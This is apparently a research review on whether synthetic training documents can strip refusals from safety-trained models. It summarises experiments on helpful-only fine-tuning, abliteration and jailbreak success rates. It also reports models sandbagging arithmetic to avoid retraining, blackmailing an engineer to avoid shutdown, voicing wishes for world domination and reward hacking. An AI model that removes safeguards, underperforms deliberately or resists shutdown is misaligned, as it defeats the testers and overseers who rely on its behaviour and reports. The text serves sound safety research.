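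This is good evidence that statements about what an assistant is can change the choices of models that have already had chat training. It supports the proposal less directly, for two reasons. The models spoke as the assistant throughout training, so they did not have to work out that the statements applied to them. They also chose between options in imagined scenarios, and neither option required them to produce anything harmful.

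Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account covers. Some strings of apparent nonsense make models comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to see why they would persuade a character. Marks and colleagues respond that such a string disrupts the model's portrayal of the Assistant and forces its reply to begin with agreement, after which an answer is the most likely continuation. This would also explain why one of Stastny's alternatives to documents, training the model only to say that it is happy to help, might work.

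### A norm for assistants, or a habit of words

A model might learn from documents what assistants generally do, without forming a detailed picture of its own character. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested documents of this general kind by training models from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in difficult situations. Some models read about systems that behaved well, others about systems that behaved badly. The researchers then described a situation to each model, addressed it as an AI assistant, and offered it a good and a bad course of action.

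Without the synthetic documents, the model chose the bad action 45% of the time on the first set of questions and 40% on a second set that the documents had not covered. Documents about well-behaved systems reduced these rates to 9% and 6%. Documents about badly behaved systems had far less effect, raising the first rate to 51% and leaving the second at 40%. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so even the model trained on documents about misbehaviour showed no clear preference for it.

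After identical chat and safety training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on documents about good behaviour chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without synthetic documents. The model trained on documents about bad behaviour also chose badly less often than the model without synthetic documents. Whether a model would imitate an assistant that answers everything probably depends on how the documents present that assistant. An assistant that trusts its users and serves them well might count as well behaved, but safety-trained models have seen examples that treat complying with harmful requests as bad conduct.

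*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives another reason to take a general norm seriously. It finds that models' self-descriptions are mostly generic, which would make sense if models learned a shared picture of AI assistants from text but little about their own particular habits. A model without a separate picture of itself might well use the general one. But the paper also finds that a model's answer about how it would act is poor evidence of how it does act, so changing the general picture could change the model's self-description without changing its refusals.

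A simpler explanation is that the documents only strengthen associations between words. Training on text that repeatedly places "assistant" near "happy to answer" makes the model more likely to produce the second phrase after the first, even if it has no understanding of an assistant's character. This could easily explain one of the Qwen3 tests, in which documents claimed that Qwen3 often uses the name "Thorne" and the model began to use it. It could also explain part of the increase in reasoning about reward after training on documents that described honest conduct.

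Simple association does not explain Hu and colleagues' main result, because two sets of documents with similar vocabulary moved behaviour in opposite directions. Nor does it explain why English descriptions led Berglund and colleagues' models to write in German. In Hao and Ho's study, models that identified with their parameters approved of deleting them 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over the work, but only 18% of the time if an unrelated model would. Both proposals mentioned deletion, so the word alone cannot explain the difference. More complicated associations might, but a sufficiently complicated set of associations is hard to distinguish from a model of a character.

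### What each explanation predicts for refusals

The explanations lead to different predictions about which documents would work. The predictions below are inferences, and they apply only if the documents affect refusals at all.

| If the model mainly… | Documents naming this model | Documents about AI assistants generally |
|---|---|---|
| predicts its own persona | It refuses less under its own name, with little change under another | A smaller change, because the model has more specific evidence that its own character refuses |
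| learns a norm for assistants | A small change under any name, because one assistant is weak evidence about the rest | A larger change, similar under any assistant's name |
| learns associations between words | A change when the prompt contains the name or other words from the documents | A change when the prompt contains words such as "AI assistant", whatever character it describes |

The Qwen3 results mostly fit the first row, since whether the model made the error often depended on the name in the prompt. The Great Wall myth fits the second row better, although the model already knew it before training. Hu and colleagues wrote about Claude by name and did not test their models under other names, so their results fit either row. Tice and colleagues wrote about AI systems in general, and their results support the second row, but they did not compare documents about a particular model. Nobody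 seems to have trained the same safety-trained model on both kinds of document and measured its refusals under several names.

Such an experiment would also need a third set of documents, with the same vocabulary, about an assistant that refuses harmful requests. If training on these also made the model comply more, the cause would mainly be the repeated words, or perhaps general damage to its refusal training, rather than the character described.

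## What happened when documents described an assistant that never refuses?

Nobody seems to have tested this with documents alone, but Khursheed and colleagues ran a partly similar experiment. For *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (June 2026), they trained models on documents based on their helpful-only constitution. The finished models complied with harmful requests at a high rate.

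However, models that received only the anti-refusal training also complied at a high rate. The study can therefore show what the documents add to a model that has already stopped refusing, but not whether they would make a model stop refusing.

### Faults in existing helpful-only models

Khursheed and colleagues already had a way to make models comply, and they wanted to use documents to repair the side effects of anti-refusal training. To find out what needed repair, they first tested five existing helpful-only models. Three were versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and the fourth was Jinx 32B, made from Qwen3-32B. The fifth was an "abliterated" version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, made by removing a direction linked to refusal from the model's parameters.

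Most of these models complied with almost all the requests in StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts that researchers use to measure refusals. The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused some, and Opus 4.5 refused fewer. After giving a harmful answer, Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret and called it inappropriate if the user asked about it.

Most of the models also still complied with harmful requests when a system prompt told them to refuse, although they could obey other system prompts. A model that does whatever it is told would be expected to obey this one too. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that such models may have broken refusal mechanisms rather than a general disposition to follow instructions.

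Some of the five models were misaligned in ways that had little to do with refusal. Jinx, the worst of them, suggested dangerous or criminal actions to users, wrote that it wanted world domination, and occasionally invented a system instruction to ignore human laws. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more rarely, usually by writing that it wanted fewer safety filters so that it could serve users better. Most of the five also supported users who described delusions, perhaps because their tendency not to refuse had extended to not disagreeing.

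The Qwen models show most clearly that a model can stop refusing and still not help. Khursheed and colleagues asked about subjects that the Chinese Communist Party treats as sensitive, and counted an answer as censored if the model refused or gave the party's line. With reasoning on, the ordinary Qwen3.5 model gave the party's line in 72.5% of cases and refused in another 21%, so it censored 93.5% of its answers. The abliterated version never refused, so abliteration would have looked like a complete success if judged by compliance rate alone, but it gave the party's line 96.5% of the time. Jinx censored 55% of its answers, and the three Claude models censored between 0% and 6.7%.

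### Three training recipes

Khursheed and colleagues then made their own helpful-only models from Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, all of them already safety-trained. They used three recipes:

- The simplest was anti-refusal training alone, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.
- In the second, the researchers added conversations that questioned the model about the helpful-only constitution. During reinforcement learning, a grader scored the answers to these questions, and to the harmful prompts, by how well they fitted the constitution.
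- In the third, they also trained the model on synthetic documents based on the constitution. The documents came after the model had imitated the compliant answers and the conversations, and before reinforcement learning.

All three included mathematics problems as well. The results below are for models that reasoned before answering.

| | Anti-refusal training only | With questions about the constitution | With questions and documents |
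|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | At a high rate | At a high rate | At a high rate |
| Is broadly misaligned | Somewhat, and usually more as training went on | Less | Less |
| Expresses regret after complying, if asked | Very often | Less often | Very rarely |
| Refuses when a system prompt asks it to | Poorly | Better | Better |
| Supports users' delusions | A common fault | Still often | Still often |
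| Sandbags on arithmetic | Less than with documents | Less than with documents | More than the original or the other helpful-only models |

Anti-refusal training alone reproduced many of the existing models' faults. Haiku's misaligned answers were mostly mild, such as a wish for greater capabilities. Adding the constitution helped with most of the faults but not with delusions, even though the researchers had included training meant to address them.

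Khursheed and colleagues found that the constitution had to spell out particular behaviours, such as obeying a system prompt that asks for refusals, because they do not follow automatically from a simple description of a helpful-only assistant. If the proposal's documents describe only an assistant that answers everything, they might produce a model that keeps answering even when a developer tells it to refuse.

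The researchers trained the models entirely in English, yet the models also complied with harmful requests at high rates in Chinese. The Qwen models refused fewer politically sensitive questions in Chinese as well, including after plain anti-refusal training, which contained nothing about censorship. Refusal seems to be general enough in these models that training them to answer one set of requests makes them less likely to refuse others. But the plain anti-refusal training used demonstrations, and the effects of training on documents may not generalize as well.

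### What the documents added

Most of the improvements in the table appear once the questions about the constitution are added. The researchers attribute the reduction in side effects to the questions and the documents together, but it is hard to tell how much the documents contributed.

Stastny and his co-author Arun Jose view the same results less favourably in *Shallow Beliefs*. They say that adding documents did not improve alignment, and that the models trained on them showed more conditional misalignment than models trained on the constitution only in chat form. Conditional misalignment is bad behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances, so an ordinary test can miss it.

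Khursheed and colleagues tested for conditional misalignment by giving their models harmful prompts and then asking questions designed to reveal a desire for power. The document-trained models became slightly more misaligned after the harmful prompts, but remained much less misaligned than other helpful-only models. The researchers also searched informally for other triggers and found none that worked consistently. They concluded that their models did not seem conditionally misaligned.

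The two accounts differ mostly in what they compare the document-trained models with. These models look good compared with Jinx, but no better, and perhaps slightly worse, than models that had only the questions. Only the second comparison helps show what effect the documents had.

Even that comparison is imperfect. The third recipe contains more training than the second, as well as different content, so a difference between their results might come from the extra training. None of the three recipes uses the documents without the questions, and the questions had already taught the model much of the same constitution. Reinforcement learning came last in every recipe, so it could have strengthened or weakened the documents' effect.

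The documents also had to do less than they would in the proposal. The models had already learned to comply, so the documents only had to provide a character that fitted that behaviour.

*Shallow Beliefs* suggests that this makes a large difference. Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. The model had not strongly associated the two before. When they later taught it to hack its tests, its answers to ethical questions also became more consequentialist, as the documents implied. They used other documents to try to break a link the model already had between reward hacking and bad character. After training on these, the model spoke well of reward hacking in every kind of test they tried, but once it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents.

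Jose and Stastny suggest that synthetic documents can form new associations but don't easily override old ones. A safety-trained model strongly associates harmful requests with refusing, so the proposal looks more like the case that failed. The comparison is loose, though, because they used one model and one training environment, and they were trying to control what the model would learn from later training. Changing its behavior immediately may be easier, and they found that documents readily changed the attitudes it expressed.

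### How the document-trained model reasons and describes itself

The clearest evidence that the documents had an effect is in the reasoning Haiku wrote before its answers. The version trained only with questions often cited its constitution, naming particular entries or mentioning the instruction to be helpful. When given a harmful request, it would write that there was "no reason to refuse". The version also trained on the documents almost never did either and just started on the task.

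Khursheed and colleagues think that this version had internalised the constitution, while the other was consulting it. There is some support for this view, because the grader was not given the models' reasoning, so reinforcement learning did not directly reward one style over the other. A more mundane explanation is that the questions taught the model to talk about its constitution, and training on a long stretch of ordinary prose afterwards weakened the habit. Training on unrelated documents at the same point would distinguish between these explanations.

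When the researchers asked the document-trained models how they felt about having answered a harmful request, the models very rarely expressed regret. They usually replied that they had no feelings or ethical qualms about it.

The models' descriptions of themselves were less consistent. The document-trained Haiku sometimes said yes when asked whether it tries to refuse harmful requests, but explained that it would be following a developer's instructions and had no moral commitment to refusing. The Haiku that had only anti-refusal training described refusing as part of its own values. The document-trained model often answered "HHH" when asked whether it was trained to be HHH (helpful, honest and harmless) or helpful-only.

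The researchers treat this as a sign that the model had not fully adopted the character. The failure may be milder than it sounds, because the answer is partly true. Anthropic did train Haiku 4.5 to be helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) before Khursheed and colleagues retrained it. The constitution also called for the model to refuse when a developer asked it to. The answers do show that a model can comply with harmful requests and still call itself HHH.

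Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether their models only appeared calm. They trained probes on stories that expressed various emotions, then used them to read the internal activity of the retrained Qwen3-30B-A3B models as they answered pairs of questions. In one pair, the harmless question was which common houseplants are poisonous, and in the harmful one the user added that they wanted to put some in a roommate's food.

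Harmful questions raised activity on the probes for guilt and desperation and lowered it on those for happiness and calm. But the negative emotions generally stayed below the positive ones, so there was little sign that calm answers hid distress. The models trained with the constitution scored lower on guilt and higher on calm than the model with anti-refusal training alone, but the gap in scores between harmless and harmful questions was about as large in all of them. The constitution changed what the models said about complying much more than how they distinguished the two kinds of request.

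Some side effects remained in every version. The helpful-only models were less warm. If a user mentioned a bereavement and then asked about something else, the original models almost always offered sympathy, while many of the helpful-only models just answered the question. A system prompt that asked for compassion restored some of the warmth. The helpful-only models were also more misaligned when they had to answer without reasoning first, which suggests that part of the improvement depends on that reasoning.

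### More sandbagging

The documents made the model more prone to sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, which is a drawback for a method aimed at people who test dangerous capabilities. In an existing test for sandbagging, the model gets simple arithmetic problems along with a document that implies a high score will lead to retraining. In one version, the system prompt also gives the model a goal that retraining would interfere with, so the model can protect that goal by getting problems wrong on purpose.

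The document-trained models underperformed significantly more often than the original models or the other helpful-only models. Their reasoning included the explanation that doing the arithmetic well would hinder the goal.

This could be obedience. The system prompt gave the model a goal, and a model that follows instructions without any values of its own might do worse on the sums to pursue that goal. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. It sandbagged far more than the ordinary Opus 4.5, which often recognised the situation as a test and rejected it.

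That explanation does not cover the version of the test with no assigned goal, where the document-trained models still occasionally sandbagged. Their reasoning included goals nobody had given them, such as being deployed or not having something trained out of them. The models trained on questions about the same constitution sandbagged less, so the instruction to be helpful can't be the whole cause.

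The documents may have made the model more ready to think about itself as an AI system with a future, because they contained so much text about one, but this is a guess. Any large body of text about AI might have had the same effect, and without a model trained on other documents for comparison, we can't know whether the assistant's helpful-only character contributed.

The result matters more to a tester than its cause. If training on the documents removes refusals but the model sometimes fails on purpose, the tester has a problem that is much harder to detect than refusals.

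### Would any further training have done it?

Developers have long known that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. The content of the fine-tuning may therefore hardly matter, and refusals may fade simply because further training has changed the model.

In a test, Khursheed and colleagues replaced the data about compliance and character with the same amount of harmless data. The models still refused most harmful requests, and the researchers saw no egregious misalignment. The examples of compliance therefore accounted for most of the effect of their training recipes.

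The control covered only the stage in which the models imitate examples, so it does not show what reinforcement learning on harmless tasks would have done. It also was not designed to imitate the synthetic documents. A model that keeps refusing after harmless fine-tuning might still refuse less after training on a lot of neutral prose about AI systems.

In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) wanted to strengthen a model's defences against misuse. They made two sets of documents of almost equal size by nearly the same process, one based on Claude's constitution and the other on an invented handbook about careful work. The handbook gave advice on things like correcting mistakes and balancing thoroughness with economy, but it contained no ethics and did not mention AI. Neither set of documents contained a harmful request.

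They trained small add-ons on each set, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Most of their results are for Qwen3.5-4B, which is far smaller than the models Khursheed and colleagues used. They trained the add-ons on the pretrained version, then attached them to the finished chat model.

The documents about careful work made the chat model refuse less. On a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the unaltered model refused 76% of the time. One kind of add-on lowered this rate by 14 to 23 percentage points, and the other kind lowered it by nearly 50 points in one run. The documents also made the model's refusals easier to bypass. One automated method succeeded 44% of the time against the unaltered model and at least 97% of the time with either add-on.

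After one kind of add-on, three of four fixed ways of disguising a harmful request worked more often, and the fourth worked less often.

The documents based on the constitution had the opposite effect. With the first kind of add-on, the success rates of all four disguises fell from between 24% and 56% to below 9%. But the model also refused more innocent requests. On another set of harmless questions, the refusal rate rose by 12 to 26 percentage points from the unaltered model's 5%.

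The documents about careful work may not have been neutral. About a ninth of the text consisted of conversations in which an assistant helps a user with topics such as gardening and travel, and the researchers had filtered out conversations in which it refused. A model could have learned from the remaining conversations that assistants always help.

Lowet and Kurzeja tested whether the add-ons had taught the model to refuse less by applying them in reverse, which should then have made it refuse more. Instead, the reversed add-ons also made it more compliant. The researchers also compared the second kind of add-on with the direction in the model's activity that is linked to refusal, and found no relation between them. Both results suggest that the add-ons disrupted the model more generally. The second kind also lowered the model's score by 33 points on a test of using software tools, which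 suggests the same.

Anyone who tries the proposal could misread a drop in refusals. Suppose a researcher trains a small model on documents about a permissive assistant and finds that it refuses a fifth fewer borderline requests. Documents about careful work might have had the same effect. If so, the researcher would have learned that the safety training was fragile, but not whether the model had taken on a new character.

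The experiment also provides the best evidence that the content of documents can affect refusals. Two sets of text, similar in length and form, had opposite effects on the same model. One weakened its refusals, and the other strengthened them by describing an AI system of good character. For the proposal to work, describing an assistant that never refuses must also be able to weaken refusals.

These results are consistent with the harmless-data control. Lowet and Kurzeja used disguised requests and innocent ones that sound alarming, where a small change in the model can change whether it refuses. Khursheed and colleagues used openly harmful requests. Refusals of openly harmful requests are probably harder to remove, and the proposal is about those refusals.

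The effect of training on harmless data also depends on the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that such training sometimes made a helpful-only GPT-4o more misaligned. A model that has had anti-refusal training is much like that one. If it is then trained on synthetic documents, some of the odd behaviour that follows may come from the extra training, whatever the documents are about.

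### Models that refuse without having learned to

Khursheed and colleagues also took several open-source models that had only been pretrained and used transcripts of mathematics problems, and nothing else, to teach them to follow instructions. The models then followed instructions on other subjects too. Some of them often refused harmful requests, although nobody had trained them to.

*Base LLMs refuse too* describes the same thing in three older and smaller models. On average, they refused 48% of harmful requests after pretraining alone, while their chat versions refused 90%. Refusal training seems to build on something a model has already learned from its pretraining data.

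Refusals that appear without deliberate training probably come from pretraining text about AI assistants, including copies of conversations in which assistants refuse. If so, that is encouraging for the proposal, which would use synthetic documents to teach the opposite behavior in much the same way. But the pretraining text is vast and much of it is real, and a set of synthetic documents would be small by comparison.

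A model may refuse even if it was never trained to. In these runs, harmless training on mathematics left such refusals in place, and it may have brought them out in some models by teaching them to answer as an assistant. This is evidence against the idea that refusals are a thin layer that any disturbance will remove.

The researchers also gave anti-refusal training directly to pretrained models, where it often caused more emergent misalignment than in safety-trained models. Safety training apparently limits this misalignment even after a model has stopped refusing. Training a pretrained model on the documents would avoid having to overcome refusal training, but it would also lose this protection.

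### The missing controls

To find out what documents do by themselves, a researcher would start with several copies of one safety-trained model and train each on a different set of documents, with no examples of compliance in any of them. Four sets would separate most of the explanations:

- documents about an assistant that answers every request;
- documents about an assistant that refuses harmful requests, using much the same vocabulary;
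- documents about assistants that never touch on refusal;
- documents that have nothing to do with AI.

If all four sets made the model comply more, the cause would be general damage to its safety training. If only the first three did, training on documents about assistants would be enough to raise compliance, whatever the assistants were like. The researcher would have good reason to think the model had learned the character only if the first set raised compliance well above the other three.

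The second set also serves as a check on the experiment. It should make the model refuse more, as the documents based on Claude's constitution did. If neither set changed anything, the documents might be too few or too poor to teach the model anything about assistants, and the failure would be only weak evidence against the idea.

The sets would need to match in tone as well as in length and vocabulary. Khursheed and colleagues trained on compliant answers to the same harmful prompts from three different models, and found that the source of the answers affected how misaligned the trained model became. A reader of their post who had run similar experiments reported that plain answers did much less harm than eager or obedient ones. The reader's experiments took a week and nobody seems to have checked them, but they suggest that if the permissive assistant is always enthusiastic and the refusing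 one always grave, a researcher could mistake the effect of enthusiasm for the effect of permissiveness.

All four sets of documents would have to exclude conversations, because the question is whether description alone is enough to make a model willing to answer harmful requests. Even a transcript of an assistant helping someone with a garden would demonstrate an assistant being helpful.

Each set would also need several training runs. In Lowet and Kurzeja's experiment, the same constitution documents and the same kind of add-on raised refusals of harmless questions by 12 points in one run and 26 in another. With only one run per set, a researcher could easily mistake a 14-point gap like this for a real difference between the sets.

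A smaller experiment would repeat Khursheed and colleagues' third recipe with neutral documents in place of those about a helpful-only assistant, to test what the documents contributed. If the models still sandbagged more and still stopped citing their constitution, the character in the documents would not be responsible for either change. Another experiment would keep the helpful-only documents but omit the questions about the constitution, to test whether documents can reduce misalignment and regret without those questions. Both would still include anti-refusal training, so neither could replace the experiment with documents alone.

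## How far does a character taught through documents spread, and does it last?

Even if documents alone made a safety-trained model more willing to answer harmful requests, a tester would need to know where that willingness appears. It could spread to new topics and other languages, and from conversation to tasks in which the model uses tools. Later training could preserve or remove it.

The method works only if the character spreads to new topics. The training documents contain no harmful requests, so every harmful request is new to the model. A model that became willing to discuss burglary but not pathogens would be of little use to someone testing for biological risks.

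Whether the character carries over to tool use matters only for some tests. Evaluators can test a model on virology by asking it questions in conversation, but to test whether it could break into a computer network, they need it to run programs and react to the results over many steps.

Spread to other languages probably matters least, since a tester can usually ask in English. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found that willingness learned from English examples of compliance carried over to Chinese, but nobody seems to have tested whether a character learned from documents carries over too.

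In the simplest version of the proposal, training on the documents is the last step, so no later training can undo its effect. But the tester might then train the model further, for example to get its best performance on a particular task, and the effect would have to survive that training.

Nearly all the evidence comes from documents meant to make models safer. Researchers tend to train on these documents during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and chat training, so most of the experiments test whether a character survives later training. The proposal depends on whether a character can override the safety training a model has already had.

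### New topics

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed that documents can determine how a model generalizes a narrow habit. They wrote two versions of a Model Spec (another name for a constitution). Both included the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a liking for affordable, easy-to-get things and the other by a liking for things associated with America.

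The researchers trained two copies of a pretrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters, each on documents about one of the specs. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed the cheese preferences. The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the conversations were identical, the difference must have come from the documents.

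Li and colleagues also tested models that had been trained on the documents and taught to chat, but not trained on the cheese conversations. These models showed the intended values less strongly. This comparison is the closest to the proposal, which has no demonstrations after the documents.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models and got a messier result. They wanted to know whether the documents did more when the cheese conversations followed. If T is how strongly a model shows a value, the question is whether this quantity is above zero:

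[T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)]

Across twelve comparisons (two values in each of six models), the quantity was clearly above zero in six, marginally above zero in one, and could have been zero in the other five. But the documents often had an effect by themselves. In three of the models, the documents about America produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese conversations than with them. This weakens the case that documents steer later training. It is mildly encouraging for the proposal, which relies on documents alone, although these models had not been trained to reject pro-American views.

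Training on documents alone had no visible effect in an experiment on invented characters. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, on documents about characters who each had two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. After training on the Ducky documents, the models never discouraged friendship in the tests.

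The researchers then trained the models to explain science like a rubber duck, using examples that did not mention friendship. The models began urging users to let their friendships drift away. Across three such characters, the habit left out of the examples appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. It appeared in no more than 10% when the examples taught a similar habit instead, such as explaining science like a teacher. These rates come from only ten questions per habit, each asked ten times.

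A system prompt telling Qwen to adopt the first habit also brought out the second in about half of its answers. A model can therefore learn a description of a character but not act on it until something cues the model to play that character. The documents were not about the assistant, so the models had no reason to act like Ducky without a cue. Documents about AI assistants might not need one, but even if a tester saw no change after training a model on them, the model might still have learned something.

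A model may also learn a whole character and show only part of it. Baines and colleagues invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. In one set of documents, the clerks follow a charter of fairness rules, and in another they choose whatever earns the most. Seven of the charter's clauses can decide which crew gets a voyage. The researchers trained models on examples that depended on five of them, then tested the models on the other two, which only the documents had covered.

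GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the two clauses that the examples didn't cover 53% of the time if it had been trained on the charter documents and 19% if it had not. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models followed the five clauses in the examples almost perfectly, with or without the documents. The documents did affect behavior in situations that no later example covered, but much less reliably than the examples taught the other five clauses.

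Part of even this effect came from demonstrations inside the documents, since about half of the documents worked through a case. The researchers measured how much the demonstrations contributed by using a smaller Gemma model. After the document training, they trained it on examples where the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 65% of the time with the usual documents, 37% with documents that described the clerks' practice but worked through no cases, and 22% without any documents.

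The proposal's documents would contain no harmful answers, so they would be closer to the purely descriptive kind. A story can report that an assistant answered a dangerous question but leave out the answer. Such a story falls between a description and a demonstration, and it is unknown whether a model learns from it as it does from a worked example.

### From conversation to tools

Safety training in conversation does not always carry over to tool use. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. The models sometimes behaved badly when they had tools and a goal to protect, which researchers call agentic misalignment. In one test, the model works as a company's email agent, learns that it is about to be shut down, and has the means to blackmail the engineer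 responsible.

The Anthropic researchers think the models fell back on what they had learned about AI systems in pretraining, much of it from science fiction. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in one scenario when the AI in it was not called Claude.

They first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant did not misbehave, and the rate of misalignment fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its values and explained its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. Both sets of transcripts showed the same decisions, so most of the improvement came from including the assistant's reasoning.

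In another set of conversations, which contained no such scenarios, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice but took no actions of its own. Training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this advice worked as well as training on a set of scenarios 28 times larger, so in this case good conduct did carry over from conversation to tool use.

Kutasov and colleagues trained a pretrained model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, then used ordinary transcripts to teach it to chat. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. More text kept helping up to 350 million tokens, the most they tried. The most effective documents either resembled ordinary web text or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, like a student's essay on a country's constitution. The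 model learned the constitution's content less well when the researchers turned documents into questions and answers.

This is the best evidence that documents can change what a model does with tools without later training on demonstrations of the desired behaviour. But it comes from a developer testing its own method, and the model had not yet had any safety training for the documents to override.

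Li and colleagues got larger reductions on similar tests by combining documents with demonstrations. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence and explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. They trained two Qwen models on documents about the spec, then on short conversations that followed it. Misalignment rates fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training without the documents, on conversations that included the assistant's reasoning, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%.

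Training on the documents first also let Qwen2.5 reach the same result with about one-fortieth as many demonstration conversations. But Qwen3 did about as well without the documents when it was trained on enough conversations that included reasoning. The documents alone were much less effective than the documents and conversations combined.

They then compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second also explained the reasons for them, and the third divided them into many more specific rules and was as long as the second. Both longer specs led to less misalignment than the rules alone. Models trained on the rules alone sometimes misused a safety rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with the more specific rules and 2% with the reasons. For Qwen3 the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

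If the same holds for a permissive assistant, documents that explain why it answers everything should have a wider effect than documents that only say that it does. Which reason they give would also matter a great deal. A model taught that the assistant answers because its users are professionals doing legitimate work might still refuse a user who obviously isn't one. If it learned instead that the assistant answers because harm doesn't matter, it might answer everyone and behave badly in other ways too.

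OpenAI's researchers found much less spread. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment from March 2026 that tested documents written by Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on documents about AI systems that behaved well, a second on documents about AI systems that behaved badly, and a third on neither. They then gave all three the same reasoning training but no safety training, so the models were in effect helpful-only.

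On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models scored in the expected order, though the differences were small. On more realistic conversations, the two document-trained models mostly scored similarly, and at least as well as the model trained without the documents. On tasks with tools, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making misbehaviour more prominent, whichever kind of behaviour they described. Similarly, training a model on many documents about assistants and harmful requests might make it more alert to such requests and so more likely to refuse them, even if the assistants in the documents answered them all.

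It is hard to say why Anthropic and OpenAI got such different results. Anthropic's documents described one character and its reasons at length, while OpenAI's put various AI systems in fictional dilemmas. The models and the later training also differed. The safest assumption for a tester is that a model's willingness in conversation is weak evidence of its willingness when using tools, until someone has measured both.

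### Later training

Tice and colleagues changed the text about AI in their models' training data from the start of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, at about 1% of the data, made the models choose bad actions much less often, even after chat and safety training.

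Removing most text about AI from the web data lowered the rate of bad choices from 45% to 31%, so the models had been learning something from ordinary text about how AI systems behave. Adding good examples to the data worked better.

The documents still worked when the researchers added them only in the last 1% of the initial training. After chat and safety training, the model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents had been present throughout. Timing mattered more for documents about badly behaved systems, which did not harm the finished model when spread over the whole of the initial training but could make it behave worse, even after safety training, when added near the end. These results slightly favour the proposal, which adds its documents even later.

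However, the later training in this experiment was a weak test of whether the effect lasts, because the safety examples were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the documents were about AI systems deceiving people or seeking power. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed in the same direction as the documents.

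Baines and colleagues tested what happens when later training contradicts the documents. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The rate fell to 13% when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk chose profit over the charter.

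In conversation, the two versions of the model were nearly indistinguishable. Both recited the charter when asked how they would choose a crew, and they favored following rules over making money about equally often. Reinforcement learning produced a similar gap between words and choices in a different model, which sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

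Later training can weaken the documents' effect even when it does not contradict them. Baines and colleagues also wrote documents about an invented programming language, "Python 4", with eight unusual rules. After training on them, GLM-4.5-Air applied four of the rules about 75% of the time. The researchers then trained it on programs that used only the other four, and the rate fell to about 50%. Brazilek and Seawell (2026) report in *Helpfulness Hurts* that ordinary helpfulness training also erodes compassion taught in midtraining, by an amount that depends on the subject.

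Training on documents can still give a model some protection. When Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on agentic misalignment with Qwen2.5, they replaced some of the good examples with bad ones. With 2% bad examples, the model misbehaved 31% of the time if it had been trained on the documents and 65% if it had not. With 20%, the rate for the model trained on the documents rose to 67%, the level of the untreated model. Qwen3 did not lose its protection until 80% of the examples were bad.

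A tester who trains a model on documents and then on general conversations might therefore accidentally undo the effect of the documents, because general conversation datasets often include a few refusals.

### Would refusals give way?

These results may carry over to refusals, because a model learns to predict a document in the same way whether the assistant in it is scrupulous or will answer anything. If documents about a principled Claude can reduce blackmail in a test they never describe, documents about a permissive assistant might reduce refusals of requests they never mention.

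Hahm and colleagues' results give this argument some support. Their models had already been through chat training, and one of the invented characters wanted to conquer humanity and was interested in quantum mechanics. After training on documents about this character, models trained only to show an interest in quantum mechanics began to say that their goal was to subjugate humanity. Whatever safety training the models had did not prevent this. But stating a villainous aim is easier than giving a dangerous answer, and safety training probably guards against it less.

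Refusal training may also be shallow. Tice and colleagues cite research in which models resisted further training and reverted to tendencies from pretraining. Documents that resemble pretraining text might make such a reversion more likely. But pretrained models often refuse harmful requests too, so reverting would not remove every refusal.

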